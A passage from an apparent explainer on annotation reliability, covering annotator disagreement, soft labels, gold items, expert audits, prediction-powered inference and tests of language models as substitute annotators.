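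Even experts can be inconsistent. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement. This was one person doing a highly interpretive task without written definitions, and most labelling is probably more repeatable. But when an expert's own labels vary this much, a second annotator is unlikely to match them.

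In the same study, AI models repeated their own labels much more consistently than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. The models relabeled the items almost immediately, while the expert's rounds were months apart, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

There is no agreed waiting time for a retest. Annotators may remember their earlier answers if the retest comes too soon, and their understanding of the task may have changed if it comes too late. Retesting also can't detect a consistent mistake, since an annotator who always stops reading at the refusal will give the same wrong label both times.

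## Items on which careful annotators disagree

Competent annotators who read carefully still disagree on some items, and it isn't obvious what the reference labels for those items should be. Three of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but they needed a single label per item for the next stage of their work.

### Wording, missing information and values

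*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an unclear request, in which a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the chatbot describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays a database's command line and waits for input. Both replies fit a reasonable reading of "pretend". If the user said which one they meant, most of the disagreement between annotators would go away.

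In other cases the words are clear but a fact is missing. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), 100 people read a sentence about a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise and judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said yes and 50 said that the sentence leaves it open. The missing fact is whether the person is escaping from danger or jumping for fun.

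Differences in values are harder to remove. In another example from *Diverging Preferences*, a user asks what to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One chatbot refuses and the other starts answering enthusiastically. Two annotators can understand the question and both replies and still disagree about what a chatbot should help with.

The causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, points out that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous sentence differently.

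Giving annotators more context can increase their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked people how likely one statement was, given another. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 among people who saw only single words, 0.41 among those who saw sentences, and 0.56 among those who saw a whole paragraph. For example, people agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it didn't, while a smaller group still thought it might. Part of the increase may be due to carelessness, because longer texts demand more concentration.

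### One right answer or several

One response to disagreement is to tighten the guidelines until they allow only one answer. If a company has a written policy on what its chatbot refuses, the correct answer to the video game question is the one in the policy. An annotator who disagrees has either misread the policy or found a gap that the company can fill.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. Their example is a 2002 project on relations between people and places, whose guidelines took more than a year to write. One rule was to treat geographic relations as static, so annotators had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital when the sentence said she had gone elsewhere to get away from it. Such labels are reliable but not valid for finding out where people are.

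Aroyo and Welty think disagreement is useful information about an item. All their crowdworkers chose the relation "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because it only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. A program that learns from these sentences should give more weight to the first one. Medical experts didn't settle the labels either, since they agreed on only 30% of sentences. They also tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express.

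Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their evidence doesn't support this. Nobody in the study doubted that antibiotics treat typhus, but people differed in how much they read into a sentence.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes "human label variation", meaning plausible differences between labels, from "error", such as slips of attention. Whether a photograph contains a bird usually has one answer, but whether a comment is toxic often has more than one plausible answer. If a dataset keeps only one label for the comment, a model that gives another plausible label loses points. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call treating disagreement as noise the "consensus trap".

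### Prescribing a standard or recording opinions

Both positions can be right, for different tasks. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive tasks, in which annotators apply someone else's standard, from descriptive tasks, in which they give their own opinions. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its rules, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

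To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
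| Control | The prescriptive question with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group shows that the guidelines caused the higher agreement. Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition agreed as little as those asked for their personal feelings, and both groups were divided over much the same posts. The base rate doesn't explain the gap in kappa either, since the figures imply that the more common label made up roughly 80% of the answers in all three groups.

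The experiment shows only that 20 people can apply the same detailed rules consistently, not that the prescriptive labels were better. Somebody still has to choose the rules. According to Wang and colleagues, 17% of 135 hate speech datasets had no definition of hate speech, and another 53% reused an earlier one. They also mention that Meta and X have both revised their policies on transphobic hate speech, so labels that correctly applied an old policy may be wrong under the new one.

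Descriptive labels have a different weakness because they describe only the people who gave them. Estimating well what a population thinks about an item can take dozens or hundreds of annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a study by Sap and colleagues (2021) that recruited 641 annotators for only 15 texts.

Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is to leave it unclear whether annotators should apply a policy or give their own opinions. If half do one and half do the other, the labels are no good for either purpose.

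One can sometimes write a standard for a question of values without taking sides. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, annotators first decide whether an issue has a recognised legal, scientific or ethical answer. If it does, they check that a chatbot's reply sticks to that answer. If it doesn't, they check whether the reply leaves out important viewpoints or pushes a single one. This lets people with opposite opinions give the same label. But they may still disagree about which issues are settled, and so apply different standards to the same reply.

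### How much disagreement survives more annotators

If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, more labels would reveal that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by having 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had an average of 39 ratings per pair.

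"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" set aside ten ratings for each sentence pair and fitted two models to the rest. One assumed that the ratings formed a single bell curve, and the other allowed several. A second peak that arose by chance shouldn't help to predict the ratings set aside. For 20% of the pairs, the second model found a substantial second peak, and models with several peaks generally predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, annotators disagreed over whether "swatting" something always means doing it forcefully. Most pairs had only one peak, so a single answer summarised them well.

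Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and called the result ChaosNLI. Two of its three parts ask whether one sentence follows from another, and contain only items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed. The third part asks which of two explanations is more likely, and its items originally had one label each. Nie and colleagues also had another 100 people label 200 items from each part:

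| Part | Items | New majority differs from the old label | Two groups of 100 have the same majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs based on photo captions | 1,514 | 25% | 94% |
| Sentence pairs from varied texts | 1,599 | 32% | 86% |
| Choosing an explanation | 1,532 | 11% | 97% |

The first two parts include disputed items by design. The changed labels make up only 4% and 5% of the full sets of about 10,000 items they came from.

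Some disputes disappeared with more labels. Three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this didn't follow. A view held by 7% of people will be the majority view in only 0.3% of random groups of five, but that is still about 30 in 10,000 similar items.

On 14% of the sentence pairs from varied texts, even two groups of 100 people chose different majority labels. The share of people choosing each label was much more stable than the majority label. A measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was between 0.04 and 0.07 for the two groups. Between the best AI models of 2020 and people, it was at least 0.21.

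### What each reference does to a 60–40 split

Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot reply written in a dialect. The reply contains a word that speakers of the dialect use among friends but others take as an insult.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dialect speakers | 6 | 34 |
| 60 others | 54 | 6 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 |

Real labels can show a similar pattern. Röttger and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

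A gold key marks one side of a disagreement wrong. Suppose a gold set of 50 items includes ten replies like this one, the key labels all ten "harmful", and everybody gets the other 40 items right. If passing requires 45 correct answers and each annotator labels such replies "harmful" at their group's usual rate, only about 1% of the dialect speakers pass, while nearly all the other annotators do. The annotators who pass then mostly agree about such replies, and their labels don't show that there was a dispute.

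Expert review replaces the distribution of annotators' labels with one person's judgment. The label will probably be "not harmful" if the expert speaks the item's dialect and "harmful" otherwise.

A majority vote of all 100 annotators gives "harmful" and discards the 60–40 split. If only five annotators are drawn at random from a large population with the same split, their majority vote is "harmful" 68% of the time, so almost a third of such replies would get the opposite label by chance. With 101 annotators the figure rises to 98%, but the label still doesn't reflect the view of the other 40%.

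The choice of annotators can also change the result. If more than 53% of them spoke the dialect, the expected majority would be "not harmful", even though nobody had changed their mind. Weighting annotators by their agreement with the majority would then increase the lead of whichever label was already ahead.

### Keeping more than one answer

A requester can keep the annotators' split as a soft label, such as 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "not harmful". A model then has to predict both numbers. One way to score the model is to add up the differences between its predictions and the soft label. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 is off by 0.3 on each number, for a total of 0.6.

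Soft labels need many annotators. For a 60–40 split, the typical sampling error is 22 percentage points with five people and 5 points with 100, so it is hard to tell a close split from near-unanimity with only five votes. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers in their medical task stabilized at around 15 workers per sentence, though they expected this number to vary by task.

A soft label also doesn't record who gave which answer, so it would be the same if the 40% were spread evenly across both groups. Reporting results by group adds this information. A model that marks the reply harmful agrees with 60% of all annotators, but with only 15% of the dialect speakers and 90% of the others.

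Some models instead predict how each annotator would label an item, so the user can choose whose predicted answers to combine. Röttger and colleagues describe one such method, jury learning, by Gordon and colleagues (2022), in which the user specifies the make-up of a panel and the model predicts the panel's verdict. On a panel with equal numbers from the two groups, the expected share of "harmful" votes would be 52.5%.

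The most direct option is to decide in advance whose judgement counts. Arora and colleagues (2020), for example, asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. A company could let dialect speakers judge replies in their dialect. Each item still gets one answer, but people can see whose answer it is and object to the choice of annotators.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which 15 teams tested systems on two tasks, predicting soft labels and predicting individual annotators' answers. The texts came from four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

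Individual annotators' labels were hard to predict when there were many annotators. On irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system was wrong about 28.9% of individual labels, while always guessing the most common label was wrong about 31.6%. On paraphrases, where the same four people labelled all 500 items, the best system missed each person's score by an average of 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the simple guess. The leading systems on paraphrases also used the annotators' written explanations, so the small number of people was not their only advantage.

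The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' answers and then combined them into soft labels. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system a lot, while demographic information hardly helped. An annotator's demographic group may therefore be a poor substitute for their earlier labels, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether such systems can predict new annotators' answers.

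### Telling variation from carelessness

Careless annotators also produce a spread of answers. Suppose a reply is clearly harmful, but 20 of 100 people click at random. About ten of them will choose "not harmful", giving a 90–10 split. Another 100 people with the same habits would give the same split, so a soft label can be reproducible and still be partly noise. A soft label would also be reproducible if 40% of people misread the item in the same way.

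Researchers can reduce this problem by testing annotators only on items that aren't in dispute. Nie and colleagues chose items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed, and hid them in the work as gold items, making up about a tenth of it. They blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. An annotator could therefore hold an unusual view of the parachute without being blocked. Testing dialect speakers only on gold items on which both groups agree would protect them in the same way.

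Aroyo and Welty left out the least clear sentences, then looked for annotators who regularly disagreed with the crowd and didn't agree with any other individual. This rule would not flag the 40 dialect speakers, because they mostly agree with each other. It might flag a dialect speaker who was the only one in the crowd.

The slider that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used also helps distinguish random responses from real disagreement. Random ratings spread along the whole scale, while ratings from people with two different interpretations form two clusters.

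Another method, which takes more work, is to ask annotators for their reasons. For VariErr NLI, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably a slip if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate alternative if other annotators also accept it. This method can expose a shared misreading, because the explanations show what the annotators were thinking, but the second round required 7,732 extra judgements.

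### Preferences between AI answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. How much people agree depends on what they compare. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was nearly 80% on answers to 300 prompts. Experts who compared AI-written research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed 71.4% of the time. Their kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for reports on the arts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for dialogues about dementia care. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

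A model can predict the majority's answer more often than two individuals agree with each other, so the paper on research reports is wrong to call its 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Three experts judged each pair of reports, and they were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. A model that always chose the majority's answer would match an individual expert about 86% of the time (0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3). Similarly, the AI judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

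Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators prefer different answers. They counted a pair of answers as disputed if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted possible causes, often several per pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disputes reflect individual taste.

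A difference in length doesn't prove that each person has a settled taste for long or short answers. Checking this requires asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

Leaving ties aside, a match rate of 68% is consistent with each person having a fixed preference between two answers and reporting it correctly 80% of the time. If so, two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, about as often as many real pairs of people do. Inconsistency could therefore account for much of what looks like a difference in taste. But with so few comparisons, the true rate of repetition could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. These answers also differed in how they used stored information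 about the user, which may be unusually hard to judge.

Labels also depend on who the annotators are. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two pools disagree widely about individual items, but that a ranking of only a few AI models can hide this. Either pool may therefore give similar results about which of six models is best, but a chatbot trained on the individual labels learns different preferences from each pool. Few datasets allow such a comparison, because most publish only combined labels or have one person label each item.

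Companies often use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A 60–40 split should produce a difference of about 0.41, and a 95–5 split a difference of 2.94. But if the reward model sees only the majority's choice, both pairs look the same in training.

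Zhang and colleagues found that reward models from 2024 scored two answers nearly as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored answers on a five-point scale. The average gap between two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. Training on every annotator's label did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, its chance of identifying the disputed pair was 16 percentage points higher.

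AI judges that compare chatbots had a similar fault. They consistently picked a winner even when people were divided. This penalised chatbots that asked users to clarify an unclear request, such as the one about the PostgreSQL server.

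## Combining the three references on one budget

Few projects can afford an expert for every item, and gold items and votes each miss problems that the other would catch. A requester with a fixed budget has to decide which check to buy for which items. The table shows how well each one reveals the most common problems:

| Problem | Gold items | Expert review | Several votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
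| Careless work | Yes, and cheaply | Yes, but at a high price | Yes, if most annotators are careful |
| A misreading that all annotators share | Only if some gold items invite the misreading | Yes, if the expert also sees unanimous items | No |
| An ambiguous guideline | Rarely, because the key assumes one reading | Yes, if several experts label separately | Yes, unless everyone picks the same reading |
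| Missing information | Rarely, because requesters choose clear items | Yes, if the expert may answer "can't tell" | Partly, as split votes |
| Answers from outside the intended group | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Gold items cost little. In a job with 30,000 paid answers at $0.10 each, making gold items 5% of the work adds about $160, and an expert who charges $5 an item could write 60 of them for $300.

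All three checks are weak on the last row. If a project wants nurses' opinions but a student answers, the student's labels may still look sensible, and so may those of an annotator who secretly uses a language model. The requester needs another way to find out who is answering, such as checking credentials before the work starts.

### Sending split votes to an expert

Suppose a requester has 10,000 yes-or-no items and buys three votes on each at $0.10 a vote. Every annotator is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An expert who never makes a mistake charges $5 an item.

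All three annotators are right on 51.2% of the items and all three are wrong on 0.8%. The other 48% have a split vote. On a fifth of those, two annotators outvote the one who is right. The majority is therefore wrong on 10.4% of all items, which leaves 1,040 wrong labels in the dataset the requester gets for $3,000.

If the expert decides the 4,800 split items, the requester pays another $24,000 and 960 of the wrong labels disappear, at $25 per correction. The remaining 80 are all on unanimous items. Finding them would mean reviewing 5,200 more items, at $325 per correction. (Anyone willing to pay for that should skip the votes and have the expert label everything for $50,000.)

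On these assumptions, however, the expert is poor value. Thirteen votes per item would leave 0.7% errors for $13,000, which is slightly better than the expert's result at less than half the price. The expert is worth paying for when some items are too hard for the crowd. Suppose the annotators are 90% accurate on four fifths of the items and 40% accurate on the rest, which still makes them 80% accurate overall:

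| Method | Errors if all items are equally hard | Errors if a fifth are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 10.4% for $3,000 | 15.2% for $3,000 |
| Thirteen votes | 0.7% for $13,000 | 15.4% for $13,000 |
| Three votes, expert on split items | 0.8% for $27,000 | 4.4% for $21,000 |
| Expert on everything | none for $50,000 | none for $50,000 |

More votes don't help with the hard items, because most annotators get them wrong. But three annotators disagree on 72% of the hard items, so most of these items reach the expert.

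A small trial can show which column is more accurate. The requester could have the expert label 200 random items, buy thirteen votes on each, and check whether the majority of thirteen is wrong less often than the majority of three. The trial costs about $1,260, far less than using the wrong method on all 10,000 items.

### When everyone misreads the same items

Suppose all items are equally hard again, except that every annotator misreads the same 5%. These could be the chatbot replies that open with a refusal and then explain the forbidden method. All three annotators give the same wrong answer to these 500 items, so the votes are unanimous and none reaches the expert.

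The rates for the other 9,500 items are unchanged. The expert decides 4,560 split votes, and another 76 items are unanimously wrong by chance. The requester has now spent $25,800 and has 576 wrong labels, or 5.8% instead of 0.8%.

Nothing in the votes gives this away, because a shared misreading looks the same as correct agreement.

Shared mistakes can have causes other than bad instructions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that annotators' rates of misses and false alarms change with how common the target is. Combining votes mostly lowered both rates, but the effect remained clear in the combined answers because it biases all annotators in the same direction.

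The expert has to review a random sample of the unanimous items to detect the problem. Of the 5,440 unanimous items, 10.6% have the wrong label. Auditing 200 of them costs $1,000 and should find about 21 errors, compared with about three if annotators made mistakes independently. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although 200 items are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

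The audit also shows what went wrong. If most of the 21 replies open with a refusal, the requester can search the whole dataset for similar replies, correct the instructions and buy new votes on only those replies. Three new votes on each of 1,000 replies cost $300.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend this kind of audit for a design with three levels. A program labels everything, two people label a random sample, and an expert reviews part of that sample. The expert should review a larger share of the items the two people disagree on, but every item they agree on must also have some chance of selection. In the paper's simulations, it worked well to have people label 10% to 20% of the items and an expert review 10% to 25% of those.

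The requester must record each item's chance of selection, because it determines how much an expert label counts in estimates for the whole dataset. If the expert sees every split item but only 200 of the 5,440 unanimous ones, each audited unanimous item represents about 27 unanimous items. The 21 errors found among those 200 therefore suggest about 570 among all the unanimous items, close to the true 576.

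### Correcting a total with a small expert sample

When the requester only needs a rate, such as how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, a small expert-labelled sample can correct the crowd's figure without relabelling the full dataset. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version of this method for predictions from AI models, and it works equally well with crowd labels. For simple averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator", an older tool from survey statistics.

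The corrected rate is

(crowd's rate on the large set) − (crowd's rate on the sample − expert's rate on the sample).

Suppose the crowd marks 8% of 10,000 replies harmful. The crowd and an expert both label another 400 replies, drawn at random from the same source. The crowd marks 32 of these harmful (8%) and the expert marks 48 (12%). The crowd's rate is therefore 4 points too low, and the corrected rate is 12%.

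In this example, the expert's labels alone would also give 12%, but the crowd's labels make the estimate more precise. If the crowd had marked 9% of the large set harmful, for instance, the sample would probably have contained slightly too few harmful replies by chance, and the corrected rate would be 13%.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

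√(variance of (crowd − expert) / n + variance of crowd labels / N),

where n is the size of the expert's sample and N the size of the large set. Suppose the expert saw harm in 20 replies that the crowd marked harmless, and the reverse happened 4 times. The differences between their labels then have a variance of 0.058, and the crowd's labels have a variance of 0.074. This gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 12% ± 2.4 points. With the expert's labels alone, the margin would be 3.2 points. To reach 2.4 points without the crowd, the requester would need about 690 expert labels instead of 400.

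The correction can also widen the interval. If 2% of replies are truly harmful and the crowd is wrong on 5%, the interval is more than one and a half times as wide as with the expert's labels alone, because the crowd's mistakes outnumber the harmful replies. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every crowd label by a weight λ. At λ = 1 the formula is the one above, and at λ = 0 it ignores the crowd. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a suitable λ it is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the expert's labels alone. In the earlier example, the best value is about 0.8, which barely changes the result.

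*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the prevalence of a disease and people's average ratings of a language model among the quantities that suit this method. In each case, the items the expert labels must be chosen at random or with known chances of selection. The gold set that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used to test their model on papers about annotation would not qualify. It contains 72 tasks from 41 papers, and labelling it took an estimated €6,300 of staff time. Of those papers, 24% are about linguistics, compared with 4% in the large collection. The set can still be used to test the model, but the model's mistakes there may differ from its mistakes on the collection.

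Any mistakes in the expert's labels also carry over into the correction. Chew and Williams replaced the expert with the combined answers of two ordinary annotators. In 1,000 simulations of each of three scenarios, they estimated how strongly the true label depended on another variable. None of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, because the two annotators tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

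Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. In the example, the requester learns that the crowd marked about 500 harmful replies as harmless and about 100 harmless replies as harmful, out of 10,000, but not which replies these are. The corrected rate is good enough for a report on the chatbot's safety, but a model trained on the labels would still learn from all of the roughly 600 mistakes.

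*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for limiting errors in the labels themselves. Each item needs a cheap label and an uncertainty score for that label. An expert labels a small random sample, and the requester uses it to estimate how many errors would remain if they accepted every cheap label below a given score. The requester then picks a cutoff that keeps errors in the whole dataset below a chosen limit with 95% confidence, and the expert labels every item above the cutoff.

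They tested this with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and an error limit of 5%. The method saved 14% of the expert labels on the political bias of news articles, 18% on misinformation and 28% on headlines about global warming. These savings are small because GPT-4o was often wrong (on 38% of the news articles, for example) and its stated confidence did not reliably show when. Routing each article to whichever of two models was more reliable raised the saving on political bias to 42%.

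The guarantee holds however bad the uncertainty scores are, but bad scores mean the expert must review more items. With the shared misreading, trusting all unanimous votes leaves 5.8% errors, above the limit. Every unanimous item gets the same score from the votes, so the method can't separate the suspicious ones and would send all 10,000 items to the expert.

### Another vote or a new item

A requester collecting data to train a model can spend the next $0.10 on another vote for an already labelled item or on the first vote for a new one. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied this choice and found that labelling everything several times can have a considerable advantage as soon as the items themselves cost money.

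A budget of $1,000 shows why. The annotators are again 80% accurate and make independent mistakes:

| Votes per item | Items, if they are free | Items, if each costs $1 to prepare | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 909 | 80% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 769 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 667 | 94% |

Going from one vote to three means giving up two thirds of the data when items are free, but when each item costs $1, it halves the share of wrong labels for only 15% of the data. The second case is common. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) points out that when labels are cheap, preparing an item can cost considerably more than labelling it.

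Sheng and colleagues also found that buying extra votes for carefully chosen items is generally better than buying them for every item. For example, the requester could keep buying votes on each item until one answer is four votes ahead. This takes 6.6 votes per item on average and leaves 0.4% of the labels wrong. For the 10,000 items in the earlier example, it would cost about $6,600, half the price of thirteen votes on every item, and the labels would be more accurate.

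The saving comes from stopping early on items where annotators agree. Annotators also agree when they share a misreading, so each of the 500 misread replies would get only four votes, all identical and wrong. The requester should spend some of the money saved on an expert audit.

### Skin photographs labelled by a crowd and checked by dermatologists

In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) combined all three references to find faults in an existing dataset. The dataset contains 16,577 photographs of skin diseases from online medical atlases, each with one of 114 diagnoses taken from its caption. They asked whether each photograph belonged in the collection, whether pairs of photographs were near-duplicates, and whether each diagnosis was clearly wrong.

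A platform that screens people for medical knowledge supplied 933 annotators, who cast 496,377 yes-or-no votes. Each question had a few hundred gold items, which gave annotators feedback and filtered out those who were inattentive. Three board-certified dermatologists set the gold answers on wrong diagnoses.

To combine the votes, Gröger and colleagues adapted GLAD, the model that accounts for each item's difficulty. In their version, a single number describes each item. Its sign gives the true answer, and its size shows how clear the item is. Because the team knew little about the annotators, their skill starts around zero, which means guessing.

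Three practising dermatologists then answered each question for 400 items. The sample covered the full range of the model's probabilities, so it included items on which the crowd was confident:

| Question | Agreement among the three experts (alpha) | Crowd matches the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Are these near-duplicates? | 0.91 | 96% |
| Does the picture belong here? | 0.60 | 96% |
| Is the diagnosis clearly wrong? | 0.42 | 67% |

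The crowd did well on the first two questions, although the 0.60 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.85, because few pictures were out of place. On wrong diagnoses, the crowd and the experts disagreed on about a third of the items, while the model had estimated that only 8.4% of its labels were wrong.

It isn't clear how much of this is the crowd's fault. If between a third and a half of the experts' answers were "yes", an alpha of 0.42 means that two dermatologists agreed on about 71% to 74% of the items, which is not much higher than the crowd's 67%. A diagnosis can be hard to rule out from a photograph alone, and the experts may also have interpreted "clearly" differently.

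The team also used the experts' answers to set a separate cutoff for each question, at the model probability where the experts began to answer "yes" more often, rather than automatically counting an item as faulty above 50%. This is a sensible way to use 400 expert labels on a much larger dataset. For diagnoses, however, both the cutoff and the headline result that 32% of the photographs have a clearly wrong diagnosis depend on the judgements of experts who often disagreed.

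Gröger and colleagues report that their ranking of programs for detecting wrong diagnoses is robust to this uncertainty. The programs' absolute scores are harder to interpret, because even a perfect program would lose points wherever the reference is wrong. The best program scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

### Language models as reviewers and annotators

A language model can cheaply screen the items on which annotators agree before an expert reviews them. In the example with the shared misreading, suppose a model that is 90% accurate, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators', labels the 5,440 unanimous items. Its labels would differ from the crowd's on 518 of the 576 items the crowd got wrong and 486 of those it got right. The expert can review these disagreements for about $5,000, which leaves 58 wrong labels in the dataset.

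But if the model also mislabels every reply that opens with a refusal, it agrees with the crowd on those 500. The expert then reviews about 550 items and corrects only 68. A random audit of the items on which the crowd and the model agree would show whether the model shares the crowd's error.

Using a model in place of an annotator calls for a different check. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs only a small set of items:

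1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 random items.
2. The requester sets one person's labels aside and counts, for each item, how many of the other people agree with the model and how many agree with that person.
3. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which they do at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
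4. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
5. The requester repeats this for every person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed under some form of prompting. No model passed on all ten, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

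Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's answer would get the best possible score. The test therefore rewards a model for repeating the majority's mistakes.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) require instead that replacing a person with the model leave agreement in the group practically unchanged. Their model met this condition on film ratings but not on political fact-checks. The condition makes sense for studies of people's opinions, but it is too strict for most labelling, because a model more reliable than the people would raise agreement and therefore fail.

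Both tests need the same people to label every item, which crowdsourcing projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the fall in alpha is reliably no more than a tenth of the distance between the original alpha and 1. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, it may fall as low as 0.56.

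The evaluation covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every type. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Every model tested on the sentiment of restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasiveness.

One image dataset had independent reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed their test were accurate. The average person was 94% accurate on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the pictures show everyday objects and animals, and people rarely make the same mistakes about those. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels. They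 also advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random could sometimes pass when people hardly agreed.

### When models help to write the answer key

The problem becomes circular when models help set the reference used to judge other models. For *DataClawBench*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a test of 492 questions about financial data. One expert wrote each question, then a second expert and several AI agents answered it separately. If they all agreed, the second expert's answer went straight into the answer key. Otherwise, a third expert examined the conflict.

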